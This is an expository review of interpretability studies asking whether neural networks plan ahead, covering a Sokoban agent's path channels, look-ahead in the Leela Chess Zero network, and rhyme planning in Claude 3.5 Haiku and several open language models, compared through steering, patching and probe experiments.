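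The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term and cover roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term and cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push, which appears in a short-term channel only after the first box has crossed.

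To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over and let the network recompute its values from the previous board alone. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. Since erasing more channels should do more damage, they also tried 37 path channels picked at random. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the non-path channels. The method is designed to spare anything the network can recompute from a single board, so it is a good test of memory for plans but doesn't show that the non-path channels are unimportant.

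They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different move, and counted how often it did so across 10,000 moves. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing them together with the agent-movement channels worked 88.1% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels alone worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The two kinds of next-action channel had the highest scores, 98.9% and 99.7%. These scores are weaker evidence of planning than they look, because the next-action channels come just before the output and hold only one move.

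Interventions based on probes scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also used channels that only correlate with the plan.

### How a path grows and dies

A small, idealised example shows how the network builds a plan. A room has rows A to D from top to bottom and columns 1 to 5 from left to right, with a box on B2 and its target on D4. One solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. Once the network has settled on this solution, the "down" channel has high values on B2 and C2, and the "right" channel has high values on D2 and D3.

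At first the network represents only the ends of a path. Kernels that respond to boxes raise the values for "down" and "right" on B2. Kernels that respond to targets raise "right" on D3 and "down" on C4, because a box pushed that way from either square would land on D4.

Next, *plan extension kernels* lengthen these pieces. A box pushed down from B2 would arrive on C2, so a high "down" value on B2 raises the "down" value on C2. Other kernels extend paths backward. A box about to go right from D3 may have come from D2, so "right" on D3 raises "right" on D2. The path from the box and the path from the target meet at D2, where a turning kernel joins "down" to "right". Turning kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

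The kernels alone would extend a path past the target and through walls. Signals from targets and obstacles prevent this by adding negative values at the squares where a path should stop.

The same negative values let the network abandon a bad path. If there are walls on D2 and C3, pushing the box down gets it only as far as C2. The value on the wall square D2 turns negative, and the extension kernels carry it back along the path to C2 and then to B2. As the "down" path fades, the network can switch to pushing the box right twice and then down twice.

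Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a larger level in which the path first ran into a wall. When they forced the negative values there to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where part of a path had faded next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes.

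One of those jobs is choosing between rival paths. Without the two walls, pushing down first and pushing right first are equally good, and both paths reach B2. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so whichever value is slightly higher soon drives the other down. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting two directions, both paths stayed active. The long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a direction planned for later can stay active while a different one has the highest short-term value.

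Leaving out the details of how the layers store information, the update for a "right" channel on one square is roughly:

new value = *f*(straight-line support + support from turns − rival directions on this square + signals from the board)

Here the support comes from neighbouring squares, the signals from the board are negative at obstacles, and *f* keeps the result within limits. Applying these simple terms many times across the board produces the plan.

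### What the mechanism explained

Paths in this network grow about one square at a time, so a shorter path usually connects first, and the first to connect suppresses the others. This suggests that the network selects whichever path connects first, though someone watching it would say that it prefers short paths. Its training seems to explain such a preference, since it deducted 0.1 points for every step.

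To tell the two descriptions apart, Taufeeque and colleagues started two routes for the network, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and left two squares of each to fill in. The network chose the longer route, which had built up stronger values. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to favour whichever route is closer to completion. This preference happens to produce short routes in ordinary play, so it would have been hard to discover from such play alone.

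Taufeeque and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its path values faded after 10 to 15 squares. To make paths last longer, they multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the carried-over channels by a constant, and the network then solved a 40×40 level. They also had to replace the last part of the network with a small probe, because the original works only on boards of the training size. The constant is 1.4 in their main text, but in their appendix the successful value is 1.2 and the plan gets stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. With a constant of 1.2, the network also solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas before it had failed above 15×15.

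Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed clear suppression between rival directions. The researchers labelled these channels automatically, using a method that matched their labels for the first network only fairly well (F1 score of 73.7%). All five networks had the same design, though, and a network with a different design might learn a different method.

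The original network also has unexplained behavior, in addition to its 21 unlabeled channels. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what determines when it switches. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network follows, for no apparent reason.

### Is the Sokoban network searching?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a way to decide what to explore next, and a way to choose between the results. The DRC has at least a rough version of each. The path channels represent future positions, and the extension kernels encode where a push would move a box. The strengths of the kernels affect which way a path grows, and competition between directions selects one.

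In their account, the network plans by growing many paths at once on top of the current board. They don't describe it stepping through complete future boards, with every box in its new place, so its planning isn't much like the search in a chess program. Growing paths works well for finding a box's route, but it is less clear how the network deals with boxes that get in each other's way.

The whole process can be accurately described as a set of learned rules, such as "if a box could arrive here moving right, consider moving it right again". This doesn't show that the network isn't planning, because a programmer's search algorithm is a set of rules too. The network's rules describe how pushes work on any square, and applying them repeatedly finds routes through layouts that were not in the training data. If the network were only recognising puzzles, its rules would match particular layouts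 to particular moves.

The DRC therefore meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions, though it evaluates paths better than whole plans for four boxes. Researchers can also read a particular planned push in a particular place and change it, which is something representationalists hoped for.

### Leela and the third move

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program. The network picks out promising moves, and the search program explores where they lead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search program switched off. The network takes a single position and gives each legal move a probability in one pass through its 15 layers. Without the search program, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

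The network had been trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. This training would have favoured any method that reproduced those results, whether it looked ahead or guessed accurately from patterns in the current position.

Leela Chess Zero's network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so each square has its own activations. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move in the activations of the squares involved, especially the one where the piece lands.

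The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, to concentrate on positions where simple rules were unlikely to be enough. They also removed the puzzles Leela itself got wrong, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the best line there. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's moves separately.

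They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and chose changes that greatly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how the log odds of the right move changed. If *p* is the move's probability,

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

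In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to about 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square that had been changed and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which takes 50% down to about 37%. In the example, then, activations at h4 matter to the knight's move even though the rook hasn't gone there yet.

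One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Removing just this link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that Leela uses information about what the piece would do from that square, such as giving check from h4.

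A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together these results are good evidence that information about a later move affects the first one. But they concern a single line of play, so they don't show that Leela compares several lines, which is what Jenner and colleagues mean by search. The puzzles were also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that had just moved there. That was true of only 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

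### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed this up by sorting puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 mattered mainly when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed on a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 also mattered more in positions leading to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate.

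Cruz also found that the same arrangement of squares had similar effects at different depths, which suggests that look-ahead is more than a collection of tricks for particular situations. A capture followed by a move elsewhere involved similar mechanisms whether it came at moves one to three or moves three to five. In most groups of puzzles, patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect. The seventh move seemed to be near the limit of look-ahead, since a probe could predict it only poorly, though still better than a probe on a random network.

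To find out whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. If the network considers both lines, interfering with a later move in one should make it favour the other. Patching the third-move square in one line often increased the odds of the other line's first move. This partly fills the gap Jenner and colleagues left, because later moves in both lines affect the choice. It doesn't yet show that Leela works out where each line leads and compares the results. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

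### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

In September 2024, the critique *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* defined calculation as carrying out moves in one's mind and evaluating the result. By this standard, finding information about the third move in Leela doesn't show that it calculates, because the information could come from recognising a pattern. If Leela's training had included thousands of knight sacrifices followed by a rook checkmate, it could recognise the whole sequence as one familiar pattern. A probe could still read information about h4, and patching h4 would still spoil the answer.

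In the discussion of the critique, one participant defended the look-ahead research by saying that its only claim was that Leela contains a particular structure. The participant also doubted that it made sense to classify Leela as doing either pattern recognition or reasoning. This doubt is partly justified, because there is no sharp boundary between recognising patterns of two or three moves and looking ahead. But the two extremes should behave differently on sequences the network has never met. A network that combines general knowledge of how pieces move should cope with them, whereas one that relies on stored patterns should fail.

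*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a different chess network, with 270 million parameters, on positions very unlike those it had trained on. The network consistently chose legal moves and also found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. The legal moves suggest that it learned general rules for how pieces move, but choosing a legal move requires no look-ahead. The good moves are more relevant to whether it plans, though a rule of thumb could also work in a new position. A more decisive test would be to remove every example of one tactical sequence from the training data, keep examples of the individual steps, and see whether the network could still find the whole sequence.

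A network's results against opponents are limited evidence of whether it plans. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights the researchers set by hand to follow rules of thumb. The Connect Four network won more than 99% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and the Othello network won more than 86%. Against opponents that searched ahead, both networks lost every game, 1,600 in total, even though the Connect Four opponent looked only four moves ahead. So beating weak opponents is no evidence of planning. Beating a searching opponent may not require planning either, because training can produce far more rules, and far better ones, than people write by hand.

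Looking for the intermediate positions would be more informative. If Leela calculates, something in it should represent the board after the pawn has taken the knight, and changing that representation should change how Leela rates the knight's move. So far, the evidence for look-ahead is weakest for the opponent's moves. Cruz could read the second and fourth moves with probes, but when they landed on squares not shared with the other moves, patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't lower Leela's rating of the first move. Puzzles in which the right first move depends on choosing between two plausible replies would help to test this.

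Research on Leela also lacks an account of how the weights produce the plan, which the Sokoban work had and which made it persuasive. Researchers can fairly say they have found "look-ahead" in Leela, but "search" remains a hypothesis until someone explains how the line of moves gets into the activations.

### When look-ahead finds the move and Leela plays another

Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted a method called the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but a different move ranked first by the final layer. This happened even with some immediate checkmates.

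Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The third move's square was still unusually important, and cutting the same link in L12H12 still reduced the odds of the right move. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. So Leela was still looking ahead on the forgotten puzzles, and the look-ahead still favoured the right move.

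The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Its later layers gave increasing weight to safe play, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

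To test whether training on these positions could have taught Leela to prefer the quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had supplied its training targets. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards that move. They think such positions probably never came up in training, and that a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games carried over to puzzles where it doesn't.

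Steering towards aggression could help for reasons other than removing an override, since puzzles tend to reward aggression. It also helped on a general set of puzzles, where it solved 34.4% of those that no layer had previously solved. With steering, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in that set but failed 129 that it had got right. The evidence that look-ahead can be overridden by something else is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the steering.

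Leela seems to both look ahead and use rules of thumb, and the two methods can yield different moves. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

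## Does a language model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

A hard chess puzzle usually has one best continuation, so researchers knew which future moves to look for in Leela. A line of verse can end in many acceptable ways, so when Lindsey and colleagues studied the couplet about the carrot, they had to work out from the model's activations which ending it might be planning.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:", then "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Either it improvised, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it planned, identifying possible last words before it started the line.

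Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected to find two parallel paths meeting at the last word, one making sure it made sense and the other making sure it rhymed. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain what they found.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph by working backwards from the word "rabbit", using a transcoder with 30 million features. Much of the important activity was at the newline, the token that stands for the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The main path went as follows:

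1. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activated features for particular words at the newline, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Once the model had written "starving", the "rabbit" features at the newline activated other features that promote saying "rabbit".
4. These raised the probability that "rabbit" would be the next token.

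The full graph also had features for words containing the "ab" sound in "grab", which may be why the model favoured "rabbit" and "habit" over words that match only the final "it".

### Changing the last word

To test the graph, the researchers changed these features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. In the first set of tests, they kept the second line fixed through "starving", changed features at the newline, and recorded what the model would write next.

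| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound and inject an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

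Suppressing "rabbit" made the model switch almost entirely to "habit", the other candidate in the graph. "Like a starving habit" makes little sense, so the switch probably came from the "habit" features at the newline rather than from the words just before the rhyme. With both candidates suppressed, no ending got more than 7%.

With the rhyme sound suppressed, the model still chose animals that could be starving, but they no longer rhymed. The "rabbit" and "habit" features also fell to less than a tenth of their normal level, as expected from the second step of the path. Injecting a new sound produced animals that rhymed with it. So the model's information about the rhyme is at least partly separate from its information about what would make sense.

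The interventions were strong: to suppress a feature, the researchers set it to −10 times its normal value, or −15 times in the test with "green". If changes that large had only disrupted the network, it would have been more likely to produce nonsense than to put the word "chimpanzee" in the right place.

By Hanna and Ameisen's definitions, these tests are evidence of forward planning, because a representation at the newline helped cause a word several tokens later. They aren't evidence of backward planning, because the rest of the line was already fixed.

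### Why the newline matters

The researchers then made the same change at each token in turn. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", using a feature that had played the same role in a different poem. The model became more likely to end the line with "green" only when they made the change at the newline.

The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the newline, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. Injecting the "green" feature is therefore the more informative test. If the feature simply pushed the model to output "green", injecting it should have worked best at "starving", just before the last word. It had no effect there, which suggests that later parts of the network get the rhyme from the newline.

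This is the most striking result in the study, but it comes from a single poem. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation* that Lindsey and colleagues also did not report the steering strength for this test. The best strength can vary a lot, and one that works at the newline might be too weak or too strong elsewhere.

### Writing towards the rhyme

To look for backward planning, the researchers built a second attribution graph, for the word "like". It included the same "rabbit" features at the newline, which activated features that normally become active before comparisons such as "like a". These made "like" more probable, and "like" sets up a comparison that can connect someone's hunger to a rabbit.

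They tested this by letting the model continue from "His hunger was" while they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline. It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". In the earlier test, the same suppression had produced "like a starving habit", because the model could change only the last word. When it could also choose the earlier words, it chose ones that suited the new ending, as backward planning requires.

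In a further test, the model wrote the whole second line. The researchers collected 500 samples for each condition, choosing each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. Without intervention, 34% of the lines ended on "habit", 34% on "it" and 22% on "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", 73% ended on "green", including one in which the carrot thief escapes the farmer, "so youthful and green".

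With the fixed line, the same kind of intervention led to "green", "gremlin green" or "rat's green" a total of 41% of the time, and two of those three are awkward. The higher figure for whole lines suggests that much of the effect came from the model arranging the earlier words so that "green" would fit.

The "green" and "rabbit" features seem to influence what a line is about as well as how it ends. Some lines that ended on other words still mentioned the colour, such as "debating whether it was green or red". Even without steering, "rabbit" sometimes turned up early in the line, as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". But English speakers usually put "green" before a noun, so a line that was merely about green things wouldn't normally end on the word, and 73% of the lines steered towards "green" did. Injecting the same feature at the end of a line of prose could separate the two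 effects. If the next sentence mentioned green but rarely ended on it, the model would have to be treating the feature differently in verse.

### A shortlist of rhymes

The samples also complicate the idea that the model chooses its rhyme in advance. Features for at least two candidates were active at the newline, and the sampled lines ended on "habit" more often than on "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as holding several possible words in mind at once, so "shortlist" seems a better word than "choice" for what they found at the newline. The tokens the model then samples favour one candidate over another, since "like a" leads more naturally to "rabbit" and "a powerful" to "habit".

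The two candidates account for only 56% of the unsteered lines. Another third ended on "it", usually in phrases like "have it" or "stab it". The model may have prepared those endings through features the researchers didn't identify, or it may have improvised them.

A handful of active features can represent a few alternative words, but it couldn't represent a plan with several parts, such as the plot of a story. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features combine to represent more complex plans, but they don't establish how.

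### Twenty-five more poems

To test whether the result held beyond the carrot couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about lighting the path of "a lone white rabbit".

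Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the injected word seems to have overridden the rhyme. The model also adapted the rest of the line to fit the word. In a poem about boxes of books, the stories made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Other lines were less successful, such as one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". One of the "rabbit" lines the researchers present as a success ends on "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

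The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that someone has inserted, not how often it makes its own. For the model's own plans, the researchers report only that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned the lines. The first explanation is plausible because even 30 million features leave out much of what the model computes, but it may not account for every case.

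### Ordinary features in an unusual place

The "rabbit" and "green" features don't seem to be used only for planning. The "green" feature also activates when the model reads the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings of it. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a word it is planning to use much as it represents a word it is reading.

Chalmers's worry about inferring an attitude from an active concept therefore applies even to this unusually clear example. The argument that the model had a plan depends on where the "rabbit" features were active and what they later caused.

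The model must also have some mechanism that makes it use the "rabbit" representation at the newline as the planned end of the line when it processes later tokens, and not just as a word that already appeared in the text. That mechanism probably depends on the attention heads, whose behaviour attribution graphs don't explain.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence is strongest for the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from the rhyme sound to the last word, altered several points along it, and found that the model changed the intermediate words to match. This meets both conditions for planning, at least in what they call a basic form. The 25 poems show that injected words can redirect other lines too, but the researchers don't report tracing a full circuit for each poem.

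People also had to decide what each feature meant and which features belonged together. Anthropic says that understanding a circuit takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The choice of features can change the results a great deal. In one of Jacopin's tests, on a much smaller model, injecting one feature made the word about 3.5 times as likely as normal, while injecting another made it about 34,000 times as likely, though its probability was still less than 1%. Lindsey and colleagues' results for "green" might have looked weaker or stronger with a different "green" feature.

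Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder used to study it are both closed, so nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment exactly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, another Anthropic team (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to study the same couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They again found signs of "rabbit" at the newline, but steering the model towards "mouse" worked only about half the time. Jacopin studied open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and found that changing the newline had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

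## Why do studies of other language models disagree about planning?

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is "a universal mechanism", present in language models with as few as a billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen studied one of the same model families and found that even its larger models rarely plan far ahead in verse. *Where's the Plan?* tested 14 models and found only one that used information about the rhyme at the newline, which is where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to hold its candidate words. Jacopin found no sign of such a plan in four small models.

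The studies' conclusions conflict more than their measurements do, because the researchers disagree about what should count as a plan and tested for it in different ways. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters. Base models have only been trained to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow instructions.

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Method and position | Result |
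|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B (Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3, Llama 3), counting base and tuned versions separately | An early representation of the ending that affects both the ending and the words before it | Steering at the last word of the first line, or at the newline | The last word works in every model, the newline works well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A representation of a future word or concept that causes it and a context that fits it | Changing transcoder features at the end of the prompt or first line | "An accountant" involves planning; couplets show forward but little backward planning |
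| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B (Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3) | An activation whose replacement redirects the rhyme | Probes and patching at the last word and the newline | Only Gemma-3 27B uses the newline |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2 2B, base and tuned | A feature that promotes a future token and changes the words before it | Subtracting features at earlier positions | Improvises the carrot couplet, plans in 13 of 60 coding tasks |
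| Jacopin | Four base models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features for the planned word, active at the newline before the line begins | Changing features at each position, and patching the newline | Effects only next to the output, none on the rhyme from the newline |

### Changing a plan or changing a cue

Maar and colleagues used ten groups of first lines, each with its own rhyme sound, and steered models between 20 pairs of sounds. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, steered lines used the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines used the original one.

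*Where's the Plan?* got a similar result by patching. When the researchers replaced the activations at the last word in every layer at once, the largest model in each family produced the other rhyme in 75% to 85% of samples. Maar and colleagues take the effect as evidence that the end of the first line holds a representation of the planned rhyme, while *Where's the Plan?* takes it to mean that most models simply keep using the rhyme word as they write.

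The second interpretation is plausible because steering a model at the last word of the first line, especially in an early layer, may change the cue for the rhyme without changing any plan. Suppose a poet is writing a second line with the first in front of her, and someone secretly changes the first line's last word from "fright" to "fear". Her line will now end on a word like "appear", even if she gives no thought to the ending until she reaches it, because she looks back at the changed word when she needs a rhyme.

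The objection also applies to some of Hanna and Ameisen's results. When they amplified features for a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or 60% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme. Without steering, it rhymed 60% of the time by the stricter standard and 80% by the looser one. They count this as forward planning because the features represent the sound the model will output, but the features also represent the sound it has just read.

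Traced circuits suggest that models often use a cue late in the line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that recognise the approaching line ending become active and make attention heads read the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features near the beginning of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes a model rhymed several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

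*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a similar head in Llama 3.2, which attends from the final token to the word the model must rhyme with and seems to copy information about its sound. The two heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma2 9B attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they make a significant difference only at certain tokens, usually towards the end of the second line.

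None of this rules out planning. A few words before the end, a model could use the cue to choose a rhyme, then make the remaining words lead up to it. But we can't tell whether this happens by steering the last word, because the rhyme would change either way.

### What happens at the newline

As explained earlier, an effect at the newline is better evidence of a plan than an effect at the rhyme word. In Gemma-3 27B, patching the rhyme word works well in the early layers, then loses most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at layer 33, where it produces the other rhyme in 63% of samples. *Where's the Plan?* calls this shift a handoff.

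The five attention heads described earlier, which account for about 90% of that peak, are in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the top three had almost no effect, so the heads seem to work together. Patching the MLPs at the newline had no effect. In the other 13 models, replacing the newline's activations in every layer produced the other rhyme in at most 7% of samples.

Those models still have information about the rhyme at the newline. The researchers trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the newline and from the first token of the second line, and measured how much more accurate the newline probes were. For Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. For Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest model showed a clear gap. Attention heads may carry the sound of the last word to the newline without any later step using it there. Researchers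 who used only probes would have concluded that Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B plan at the newline, but patching the newline hardly affected their rhymes.

Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma3 27B uses the newline, and checked this by blocking attention. The model still planned well when they stopped later tokens from attending to either the last word of the first line or the newline, and did badly only when they blocked both. Either position can therefore supply what the model needs, although the lines led up to their rhymes best when both were available.

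However, a model can move a cue without planning a word. If the poet copies "rhymes with fright" into the margin, she has made the cue easier to find but still hasn't chosen a word. The newline in Gemma-3 27B could likewise hold only a sound. Maar and colleagues found such a feature in Gemma2 9B. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is active at the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is no more active at the newline after the first line than on words with other rhymes, which may be why steering at the newline doesn't work in that model.

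A better test is whether the newline can favour one word over another with the same sound. Maar and colleagues steered the models at the newline towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. A rhyme sound alone couldn't favour one of these words over the other, so the larger model may have something closer to the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they calculated the steering direction from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so it could also have carried a difference in topic, such as darkness or lamps.

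### The correction about small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had a planning site like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, the third line of a poem ended with "about", and the model had to supply the last word of the fourth. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "out" and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when the feature was injected at the last position, and stayed near 0.000005% when it was injected anywhere else.

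A correction in July 2026 changed the reported position of the effective intervention from the newline to the last token of the prompt, just before the missing word. This matters because a feature injected there can promote the missing word directly, without any plan. The same intervention at the newline did nothing.

Jacopin's later study tested whether steering the models at the newline before the final line would change the rhyme if they wrote the whole line. With the strongest intervention, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same, so the intervention had a strong effect only on the next token.

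For that result, Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, and such features might represent a plan poorly. The last experiment avoids this possible weakness because it doesn't use features. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, and the experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%. This is good evidence that the newline doesn't carry the rhyme in these models, and that any plan they have is somewhere else or forms later in the line.

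The correction also withdrew Jacopin's broader claim that planning was invisible without transcoders. Jacopin had based this on six methods that didn't rely on transcoders and had failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. One of them, steering with a difference between activations, is close to what Maar and colleagues used successfully. The claim now covers only the six methods as Jacopin applied them.

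### Do the earlier words lead up to the new rhyme?

Backward planning is the best evidence against the cue explanation, because a model that uses the cue only at the last word would not be expected to choose earlier words to fit that word. *Where's the Plan?* did not test for backward planning. Its prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and its main measure was whether the last word had the new rhyme. The other two large studies tested for backward planning and got different results.

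Maar and colleagues used the regeneration test described earlier, in which a model finishes its second line without seeing the first. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They repeated the test on lines written under steering, and the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines. In one example, Gemma2 9B had to follow a line ending in "a bird's wing". Without steering, it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" lead naturally to "light" even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

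Hanna and Ameisen tested whether steering a model towards a new rhyme also led it to choose intermediate words that suited that rhyme. They took two versions of the second line with the same first line, one written normally and one written under steering, and removed the last word from each. Then they steered the model towards the new rhyme and compared how often it completed each version with that rhyme. If the intermediate words in the steered version had suited the new rhyme, the model should have completed that version with it more often. It did so about equally often for both. Steering had changed the intermediate words in the 8B and 14B models by more than random sampling would, but apparently not in ways that suited the rhyme.

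Hanna and Ameisen also ran the comparison with steering switched off. The steered version then led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original version. The original version was bound to score well because they had included only couplets that the model rhymed correctly in the first place, so the gap is not clear evidence that the original words had prepared for the original rhyme.

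The two tests are sensitive to different things:

- **Other sources of the rhyme.** In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the remaining words can point to the rhyme, so even weak preparation should show up. Hanna and Ameisen left both the first line and the steering in place. If these mostly determine the last word, they could hide a modest contribution from the words before it.
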